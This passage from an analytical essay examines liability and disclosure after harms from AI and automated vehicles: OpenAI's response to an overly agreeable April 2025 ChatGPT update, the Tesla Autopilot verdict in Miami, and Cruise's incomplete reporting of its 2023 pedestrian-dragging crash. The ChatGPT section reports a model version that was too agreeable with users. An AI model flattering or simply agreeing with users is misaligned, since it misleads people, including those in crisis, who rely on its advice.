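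The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or its cause excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption. A maker also remains responsible for defects that arise from updates under its control, even if the software was safe when it first went on sale.

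Some uncertainty remains, because the preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. Under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. An AI company might argue that a chatbot's answer is information too. A claimant could reply that the defect lies in the system that generates the answers. European courts will have to decide. The new directive will not help anyone harmed by the April 2025 update, which was released before the directive applies.

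### What OpenAI owes to those harmed

A company may honestly believe that it did not cause a death, and it is entitled to argue this in court. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI promised to start with the facts and to handle such cases with care, transparency and respect. Arguing that a 16-year-old broke the terms of use is hard to reconcile with that promise, because terms of use are at best a warning, and a teenager in crisis is among the people least able to follow one.

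Families also need to know what happened. OpenAI holds the conversations, the results of its safety filters and details of which version was running, while families may have none of these. OpenAI should preserve this material and give it to them without waiting for a court order, while protecting other people's privacy.

Compensation is harder because cause is difficult to prove. Most families will get nothing if they must prove it in every case, including some whom the product did harm, but a company that must pay whenever a user dies will pay for many deaths it had no part in. One solution is an independently run fund, paid for by AI companies, that covers treatment and support without requiring proof of negligence. The United States has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries this way since the 1980s. Families should still be able to sue over reckless conduct, or companies would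 have less reason to be careful.

OpenAI also had a duty to people who used the April update and never sued. Carmakers write to owners when they recall a car. OpenAI published two explanations on its website, but it did not mention contacting users individually. It could have used a short message in ChatGPT to tell them that the version they had used between 24 and 29 April was too agreeable and they should reconsider any important advice it gave them. The message would have cost almost nothing and reached people who do not read company blogs.

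In September 2025 OpenAI announced plans to send some sensitive conversations to models that follow its safety guidelines more consistently, make emergency help easier to reach and let users name a trusted contact, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Some plaintiffs want it to alert the emergency services as well. But if ChatGPT flagged 1.2 million people a week and half were false alarms, calling the police automatically would send officers to 600,000 people a week who did not need them. Some users would also stop confiding in ChatGPT, including people it might have persuaded to get help. Trained staff should therefore review the most urgent conversations before anyone calls the emergency services, and OpenAI should tell users in advance when that can happen.

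## Tesla Autopilot: names, warnings and foreseeable misuse

OpenAI argued in court that a teenager had failed to heed its warnings. Tesla makes a similar argument about people who crash while using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In August 2025 a Miami jury considered that argument in the case of a distracted driver who had killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside a road. The jury assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla.

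Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows down for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and Autosteer keeps the car in the middle of the lane. Engineers class the combination as Level 2 automation, meaning the driver must constantly watch the road and take over whenever necessary. Unlike a Waymo, which has no driver, a Tesla on Autopilot depends on its driver to correct its mistakes. The 2019 version did not stop for stop signs or traffic lights.

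### Why people stop watching

A driver who looks away while using a system that usually works will almost always come to no harm. Suppose Autopilot requires the driver to intervene once every 2,000 miles, and a driver looks away for 5 seconds in every minute. The chance that the driver is looking away when intervention is needed is 1 in 12, so this will happen about once every 24,000 miles. Driving that far may take several years, with each uneventful trip reinforcing the driver's belief that looking away is safe. But if 100,000 such drivers each cover 5,000 miles a year on Autopilot, Tesla should expect this to happen about 21,000 times a year.

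Better software only partly solves the problem. If Autopilot needed drivers to intervene a tenth as often, but they responded by looking away half the time, the dangerous moments would fall by only 40 percent, to one every 40,000 miles.

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) summarises NHTSA's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was reportedly in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Those crashes killed 14 people. In 59 crashes the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of these for at least ten. A sample of crashes cannot show how often other drivers look away, or whether the same people would have been just as distracted without Autopilot.

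In a study released in 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, gave 14 people a Tesla for a month of ordinary driving. In about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, roughly one every three miles. They learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but the researchers doubted that this made them more attentive. Fourteen people are too few to estimate a rate for all owners, but the study shows that drivers can learn to satisfy a monitoring system without doing what its designers wanted.

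### What Tesla told drivers

Tesla's most accurate warnings were in the owner's manual. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), a pretrial ruling in the Miami case, quotes 16 passages from the manual. One restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads, with a "fully attentive driver", and warned against using it on city streets or where there might be pedestrians. Another warned that the cruise control might not brake for a vehicle only partly in the lane, especially above 50 mph.

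Tesla supplied this manual on the car's touchscreen, where drivers had to look for it, but the shorter messages on the display were hard to miss. Drivers had to agree to pay close attention before using Autosteer for the first time, and each time they switched it on, the display showed a message to keep their hands on the wheel. Judge Beth Bloom considered these messages closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention that a driver who ignored them could kill someone.

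The company's public statements gave a different impression. Tesla captioned one commercial with the claim that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" in 2016. Two days before the Florida crash in April 2019, he predicted that within about a year human intervention would make the car less safe. He thought Tesla would need to keep checking for hands on the wheel for at least another six months.

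Much of this was about future cars, as Tesla later pointed out. But a buyer who heard that supervision would be unnecessary in six months could easily conclude that it was already nearly unnecessary.

The name "Autopilot" also implied more capability than the manual described. NHTSA concluded that it could lead drivers to trust the system too much, and noted that other carmakers generally preferred words like "assist". In 2019 IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five such systems, giving them only the names. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with at most 33 percent for any other name. The respondents were members of the public, and owners who see the on-screen messages may know better. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself.

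The car's behaviour also contradicted the manual, which restricted Autosteer to highways. Tesla let drivers activate it on two-lane country roads, and a driver who found that it worked there had a reason to doubt the restriction.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S after dark on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida. The two-lane road is mostly unlit and ends at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car continued to steer. The display showed a message that the cruise control would not brake.

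About a minute after that message, he had dropped his phone and was reaching for it on the floor. The car's computer detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or brake. Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 150 feet away. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

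McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. He later accepted that a driver watching the road would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that stopping at the sign was his job, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and wrongly expected it to brake for a parked car if he didn't stop.

Tesla had evidence that McGee was a risky user. In three months of ownership, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locked him out for inattention. He often pulled over and shifted into park and then back into drive to restore Autopilot. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not train him or significantly restrict his use.

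### What design could have prevented

Under ISO/IEC's ranking of protective measures, Tesla should have relied on warnings only for hazards that it could not reasonably have reduced through design changes or guards.

Tesla could have restricted Autosteer to the roads the manual allowed. Engineers call this geofencing, and General Motors already used it in its Super Cruise system. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that geofencing made little sense for a system that followed lane markings instead of maps, and that of more than 70 models offering driver assistance in 2019, only the Cadillac CT6 had a geofence. That car let drivers take their hands off the wheel, so Cadillac had more reason to limit where they did so. But Tesla's software already treated Card Sound Road differently from a highway when it capped the speed at 45 mph, so it could presumably have blocked Autosteer there too.

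Tesla also argued that a geofence would have deprived drivers of a safety feature. This conflicts with its own manual, which warned against using Autosteer on the roads where a geofence would have blocked it. If that warning was right, blocking Autosteer there would not have made drivers less safe.

A camera aimed at the driver's eyes would have been a guard. According to Tesla, only four cars had one in 2019, and the best industry practice for a hands-on system was to check for hands on the wheel. The car detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, while he was feeling around on the floor for his phone. Tesla cites this as proof that he was in control, but it also shows that the sensor could not detect whether a driver was watching the road.

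The easiest measure to implement was a longer lockout. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims, proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements. Tesla already counted these, so it only had to change its software. McGee had 23 forced disengagements in three months, so he would have spent much of that time without Autosteer. The victims' experts conceded that nobody could be sure he would then have left his phone on the floor, but he could not have relied on the car to steer while he looked for it.

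Tesla's defence is strongest on automatic braking. In 2019 carmakers designed emergency braking to prevent a car from running into the back of another in its own lane. Tesla maintained that no car on sale could have avoided hitting the side of a parked vehicle at McGee's speed. It also said that its car had detected the Tahoe only in a "shadow mode" that collected data and could not control the brakes. Braking for objects outside the lane would also have produced more false alarms, and a car that stops for no reason may be hit from behind. The manual's warning was probably the best available protection against this hazard.

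### The verdict and the appeal

Tesla said before the trial that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that Autopilot had nothing to do with it (Fortune, 2025). McGee had already settled with the victims separately. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first such case with a third-party victim.

Judge Bloom let the claims of defective design and inadequate warning go to a jury. She rejected a claim of negligent misrepresentation because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. Tesla had argued that everyone knows distracted driving is dangerous. The judge thought the proper question was whether everyone knew that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was dangerous. Given Tesla's own publicity, she could not say they did.

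The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the company's share of the compensation as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also imposed $200 million in punitive damages on Tesla alone.

| | Tesla's payment |
|---|---|
| Compensation (33 percent of about $129 million) | $42.6 million |
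| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total | $242.6 million |

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. It had already complained that the jury heard prejudicial evidence about Musk's statements, other crashes and Tesla's handling of the crash data, though the judge had found no bad faith in how Tesla handled the data.

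Several groups supported Tesla in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company should not be punished when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

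### The recall and the regulators

Investigators had recommended both main safeguards before McGee bought his car. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB advised six carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. Tesla did not respond, and later said in its defence that NHTSA had rejected this advice.

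By 2023 NHTSA had reached a similar view. On 12 December that year, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States. NHTSA quotes Tesla's admission that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reported that Tesla nevertheless disagreed with the agency's findings.

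The remedy was a software update that, according to Teslarati, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs, and suspended drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the victims, thought such a suspension would probably have kept McGee off Autopilot on the day of the crash. The update still did not confine Autosteer to the roads Tesla had designed it for.

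NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, had the update by January 2026. Software updates are easy to deliver, and this figure does not measure whether drivers pay more attention. In April 2024 the agency opened a review of the update's effect. According to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*, the agency had learned of at least 20 crashes in updated cars and objected that part of the update required the owner to opt in and was easy to reverse.

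Without a count of miles driven, 20 crashes cannot show whether the crash rate fell. In a more informative test, the agency covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). A driver could therefore defeat the camera by covering it with tape. How much the recall improved attention in ordinary use remains unclear.

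In December 2025 California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had marketed its cars deceptively as having "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences for 30 days, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing, and dropped the threat in February 2026 after Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" to sell cars in the state. The more advanced system is now called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which at least includes the driver's duty, although "supervised" contradicts "full self-driving". Buyers are also suing over Tesla's "self-driving" promises. Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class* reports the company's argument that nobody has shown that every buyer in the group saw the webpage in question.

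Most of the open federal investigations concern that newer system. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) describes their status in July. One, covering 3.2 million cars, is examining why the software failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility, and has reached the stage that can lead to a recall. Another concerns 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws, with nearly two dozen injuries. NHTSA has also opened 46 special investigations of individual Tesla crashes in the past decade, more than a dozen of them fatal.

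Some suspicions about Tesla's driving software have not held up. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver said he had been using the self-driving software, but the NTSB found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to the floor. In July NHTSA closed an investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). That finding slightly weakens Tesla's case against more cautious braking, though a system that braked for objects outside the lane might cause many more false alarms.

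### The driver's duty and the maker's

An adult who has been told to watch the road is responsible for watching it. McGee was speeding, knew the junction well, and could have prevented the crash by looking up. If drivers could shift their duty to the carmaker by ignoring it, careful drivers would pay higher prices to cover the careless ones. Tesla adds that almost any safety feature, even a seat belt, may embolden a few reckless people. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups warn that companies will drop useful features if each one creates a duty to add more.

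This establishes that McGee was at fault, and the jury agreed, but it does not rule out fault by Tesla. Two parties can each have a duty to prevent the same death, and one's failure does not excuse the other. McGee's inattention endangered the people near one car on one evening, while Tesla's choice of safeguards applied to every car it sold with Autopilot. Tesla could also measure how often drivers were inattentive and lower that rate.

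The argument that the driver is responsible is weakest when applied to bystanders. Benavides Leon and Angulo never agreed to Tesla's conditions, which McGee had accepted on a touchscreen, and a warning to McGee could protect them only if he obeyed it.

The opposite view, that a maker who can predict inattention must design for it, demands too much if taken literally. Carmakers can predict that people will speed, drive drunk and text even in cars without automation, and no design can prevent every resulting death. Some restrictions would also make a car less useful, or lead drivers to turn off a feature that protects them.

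The duty is more reasonable if it covers misuse that the product itself makes more likely and that the maker can reduce without undue burden. Autopilot makes misuse more likely because it takes over the tasks that keep drivers alert. The longer lockout clearly met the second condition in 2019, and a limit on road types probably did too. It is less clear that eye-tracking cameras met it, since few competitors had them that year, but leaving them out of a new design would be hard to justify now.

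Industry custom is a partial defence, because an engineer may reasonably wonder whether a safeguard works if nearly every carmaker omits it. But Tesla had its own records of people like McGee. It had also encouraged more trust than competitors who called their systems "assist", and a company that raises its customers' expectations needs stronger safeguards.

Assigning Tesla one third of the fault therefore seems defensible, although no formula yields exactly 33 percent. The full punitive award is harder to defend because most of Tesla's competitors omitted the same safeguards. That makes Tesla's conduct look less exceptionally reckless, even if its publicity made matters worse.

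### What a truthful warning would contain

For the 2019 version of Autopilot, an honest statement to an ordinary driver might have been:

> This car will not stop for stop signs or red lights. It may not brake for a parked vehicle, especially above 50 mph. If you press the accelerator, the cruise control will not brake. The system will usually work, and after a while you will probably start to look away without noticing. People have died when drivers relied on it. Use it only on highways.

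The sentence about looking away matters most, because the manual had an instruction to stay alert but no warning about how hard that would be. Tesla should also publish the number of times drivers have to intervene per 1,000 miles, by road type and software version, so that buyers and researchers can see how large the remaining risk is.

Even a good warning would not reach everyone. McGee never opened the manual. In an experiment by the communication researchers Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch, 543 students signed up for a fictitious social network, and 98 percent failed to notice that its terms required them to give up their first-born child. Safety warnings may get more attention than terms of service, but people who read them still don't always comply. In laboratory studies by the psychologist Michael Wogalter and colleagues, most participants obeyed a warning to wear protective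 equipment when the equipment was within reach, but few did when they had to fetch it. Watching an empty road for an hour takes far more effort than putting on goggles.

Tesla's supporters seem to accept this. In its brief, the Chamber argues that more warnings would have been pointless, citing a news article on why most consumers ignore warning labels. If so, that is a reason to rely on design and guards, and it undermines the claim that Tesla had done enough by warning McGee.

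A carmaker could test whether its warnings work by asking 300 new owners, after a month of driving, what the car will do at a stop sign or when it approaches a parked truck. If none of them got it wrong, the maker could estimate from the 3/*n* rule that less than about 1 percent of owners have a dangerous misunderstanding, which could still be 20,000 drivers in a fleet of two million cars.

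## Cruise in October 2023: what a company must disclose after a crash

After a crash, a car's maker usually knows more about what happened than the victim, the police or the regulator, and it has reasons to withhold some of that information. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), was in this position on the night of 2 October 2023, when one of its cars ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging. Cruise briefed five sets of officials that day and did not volunteer it to any of them.

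Most of what outsiders know comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with a state regulator. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. An engineering firm, Exponent, analysed the crash itself. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

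### The crash

The Cruise car, which had nobody inside, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, which threw her back into the path of the Cruise car, and then fled.

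| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She steps into the crosswalk and crosses the Cruise car's lane while it speeds up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands 21.5 feet ahead of the Cruise car |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
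| +1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again, with her underneath |
| +8.8 | It stops for good |

A human driver in the Cruise car's place would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Exponent assumes that people need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and more than a second after that to stop, but the Nissan struck her only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

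It is less clear that the collision was unavoidable for a computer. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had commanded braking by the time she landed, 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her. But the software had checked only whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the car's path, not whether they might collide with each other. Koopman adds that the car sped up while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. When it released the report, Cruise still maintained that its car "unavoidably struck her".

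### Why the car drove on

Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person. After a side collision, the car was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane so that it would not block traffic.

The software inferred where the car had been hit from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. The woman was so low and close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. So the software placed her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact.

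The car was already in the outermost lane, so even then it had no reason to move. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software looked for another place to stop. The car set off a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. One of its cameras had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The car stopped because her body made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

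Exponent found no broken part and no software fault in the narrow sense. The car misjudged where she was and then behaved as designed. A remote worker in Arizona connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that the car would not have dragged her if it had waited for a remote worker to confirm that it could move. He suspects that complaints about stranded Cruise cars blocking the streets had encouraged the company to get them out of the way quickly.

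### Who knew, and when

Contractors were the first people in a position to know what had happened. According to Cruise's interview notes, one remote worker said you could "see and hear the bumps", and another saw the car pulling over. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the car and took more than 100 photographs. None of this seems to have reached Cruise's managers that night.

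At 3:45 a.m., Matt Wood, an engineering director, worked out from the car's data that it had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in a chat channel with 77 people. Staff discussed the dragging at a 6 a.m. meeting attended by more than 100 people, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. A 45-second video from the car's nine cameras had been ready since 2:14 a.m. and showed the dragging in one of its nine panels, but nobody noticed until 6:28.

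Cruise then spent the day briefing officials and reporters.

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise showed or told them | When they received the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | Full video over a poor connection; no mention of dragging | No record of a copy |
| NHTSA | Video cut out before the car moved again; no mention of dragging | Same afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: most Cruise staff recall the full video, with glitches; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | 13 October |
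| California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services | A phone call with no mention of dragging; the two sides disagree on whether Cruise offered the video | 19 October |
| City police, fire and transport officials | Full video, played clearly several times; Cruise confirmed the dragging when asked | No record of a copy |
| Reporters | A clip that ended at about the moment of impact, and a statement that the car had come to "a complete stop" | Never |

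NHTSA's form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise omitted the dragging from both the written report it filed that afternoon and the update it filed about a week later. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, at GM's urging.

### Why a video seemed enough

Cruise usually briefed regulators by playing a video and answering their questions, and staff told the lawyers that "the video speaks for itself". Staff were also preoccupied with early news stories that blamed the Cruise car for the whole accident. The stories left out the Nissan, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention it. One executive wrote that the company was "under siege". Staff went into the briefings to show that a human driver had in fact hit the woman first.

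A video informs an official only if the connection works and the official watches the right one of nine panels, understands it and asks about it. This happened in one of the four meetings. Some Cruise staff recalled that officials in the DMV meeting were too shocked by the Nissan's impact to keep watching.

The staff also knew that the dragging mattered. Their notes for the NHTSA meeting call it the "biggest issue candidly", and they had prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it. After the meeting, a company lawyer noted in a message to a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and said he expected questions once NHTSA had the full copy. A phone call would have given NHTSA the missing information. Dan Luu, who published a condensed version of the report, argues that conduct like this is normal in technology companies and that Cruise was probably more open than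 most. If he is right, that is a reason to worry about companies that now release AI products for medicine and traffic but still work like software businesses.

### Lying, misleading and staying silent

Lying means asserting something you believe to be false so that someone else will believe it. True statements can also mislead, since misleading means creating a false belief by any means. Silence is often innocent because people don't have to disclose everything, but it misleads when the listener has good reason to think the account is complete.

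Cruise's claim about "a complete stop" shows that the first distinction can matter very little. Its communications staff drafted the line soon after midnight, before they knew about the dragging, so it began as an honest mistake. But they kept giving it to reporters well into the afternoon, when senior members of the team knew about the dragging. Readers took the line to mean that the car had stayed where it was, so they were as badly misinformed as if Cruise had lied. Someone could still defend it as literally true, because the car did stop for a twentieth of a second.

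The second report to NHTSA contained a false sentence that nobody seems to have written in bad faith. A paralegal asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident or the woman's condition. One replied that there was none, referring only to her condition, and the paralegal reported "no updates". No lawyer checked the sentence. Large companies can easily produce falsehoods this way, so a duty of candour has to include finding out what colleagues know.

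The DMV briefing was misleading because Cruise left out the worst part of the crash. Officials reasonably assumed that the company's account included it. One state official later said they felt "punked".

People disagree about whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to city officials, which a company trying to hide the dragging would be unlikely to do. But some employees recalled colleagues being relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet". A person who hopes that officials will overlook a fact is not being candid with them, even if the video they are shown includes it.

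Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Companies sometimes admit such things to avoid a trial, so the admission does not prove what any one employee was thinking. But it makes the law firm's more generous conclusion harder to rely on.

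Regulators don't always need to decide whether a company meant to mislead them. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), which ordered Cruise to explain itself, says that a company can break the commission's rule against misleading it by leaving out essential facts, even unintentionally. This seems right for a safety regulator, which needs the missing fact just as much when the omission was careless.

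### What it cost

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 because of how the car had behaved and because Cruise had not disclosed it. Within days, Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. It also recalled 950 cars for a software update that would have kept the car still after the crash. Such repairs may not work, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, the chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 percent of its staff.

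| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| California penalty, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA consent order, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Federal criminal fine, November 2024 | $500,000 |
| Reported settlement with the injured woman | $8 million |

The California Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, the most it could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the commission asked why the company should not pay the full amount. The commission rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024), which also reported the settlement with the woman.

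NHTSA's *Consent Order* also required Cruise to report regularly for two years on its mileage, software updates and traffic violations. Under the criminal agreement, prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its promises within three years. GM had already agreed in 2015 to pay $900 million to settle charges that included hiding facts from NHTSA, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

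The three penalties come to about $2.1 million, which is trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose, more than the crash, was the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi service, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, so the crash may only have hastened a decision GM would have made anyway.

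### What a company owes after a crash

A company's first duty is to preserve the evidence, since it cannot disclose what it has lost. Cruise downloaded the car's data promptly, but Koopman found no sign of a methodical plan to save communication logs or the car's exact configuration. Cruise later could not establish which video it had shown the DMV. For a system that uses machine learning, engineers should save the model's version, inputs and settings before anyone updates it, and keep a copy of whatever they show investigators.

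The company should then volunteer the material facts, meaning those that could change what the listener does next. The dragging was clearly material, because any other Cruise car on the road might also have driven off with a person underneath. On 3 October, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall record. If the DMV had known about the dragging, it could have made its own decision about the fleet that day.

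A company also has to correct a false impression, even one it created innocently. On the morning of 3 October, Cruise's leaders considered amending their public statement but decided that editing it would damage their credibility. Two days later a Forbes reporter asked whether the car had dragged the woman, and Cruise chose not to reply. Cruise could have corrected the impression in one sentence: "We said that our car stopped after the impact; we have since learned that it moved again and dragged her about 20 feet."

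The injured person has the strongest claim to the truth. She needed to know which car had caused which injuries so that she could understand what had happened to her and decide whom to hold responsible. Her doctors may have needed to know how she was hurt. Quinn Emanuel was asked to examine what Cruise told officials and the press, so its report does not cover what Cruise told her. Cruise's chief executive reportedly wanted a short clip for the press partly to avoid showing her injuries. Her privacy was a good reason to keep the images off television, but Cruise could still have described the dragging.

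The duty to warn competitors is less obvious, because a company has paid for what it learns. But other driverless cars also pull over after a fault, and their makers could repeat Cruise's mistake with another pedestrian. Cruise disclosed more than most companies would. It gave up some of its legal privilege to publish the law firm's findings and Exponent's analysis, although the latter is heavily redacted in places. A fair limit would be for a company to share the hazard and how to test for it, but keep its code private. OpenAI's account of its error with GPT-4o gave other developers a similar warning.

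### Does candour invite lawsuits?

Company lawyers often advise saying as little as possible after an accident, because an admission can become evidence. The advice has some logic, since disclosure can also lead to more lawsuits. Suppose a hospital negligently injures 100 patients, only 10 find out, and 8 of those sue. If the hospital tells all 100, it will face more lawsuits unless its candour reduces the share of informed patients who sue from 80 percent to 8 percent or less.

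The University of Michigan's health system tested this by telling patients about errors, investigating them and offering compensation where it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010) that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95. But the study covered one health system and had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan.

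Later results are more mixed. In 2018 Kachalia and another team compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had adopted such programmes with similar hospitals that had not. Some of the four saw better trends in new claims and legal costs, most other measures did not change significantly, and none did worse. In *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), Benjamin McMichael and colleagues found that state laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence did not reduce lawsuits. For doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, the laws increased the chance of being sued and the average payment, perhaps because an apology alerted patients to errors they would otherwise have missed.

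The two kinds of study are compatible, because an apology alone gives a patient a reason to sue, while a programme that also explains the error and offers compensation makes suing less necessary. The evidence suggests that a company can usually afford to be candid if it is also prepared to pay compensation, but it does not support the stronger claim that honesty saves money.

Candour may cost a carmaker or AI company more than it costs a hospital. A hospital's error usually concerns one patient, but an admitted design defect can support claims from everyone the product has harmed. Candour is also more important for the manufacturer, because the same defect can go on to injure others. Silence offered Cruise little protection anyway, because there was a trail of blood on the street, bystanders were filming and NHTSA had a copy of the video.

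### What the law now requires

Cruise had one day to report the crash to NHTSA. An amendment to the American reporting rules, in effect since June 2025, gives companies five days to report a driverless car's crash if, for example, it kills someone, sends someone to hospital or involves a pedestrian. Companies report many lesser crashes monthly.

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers.

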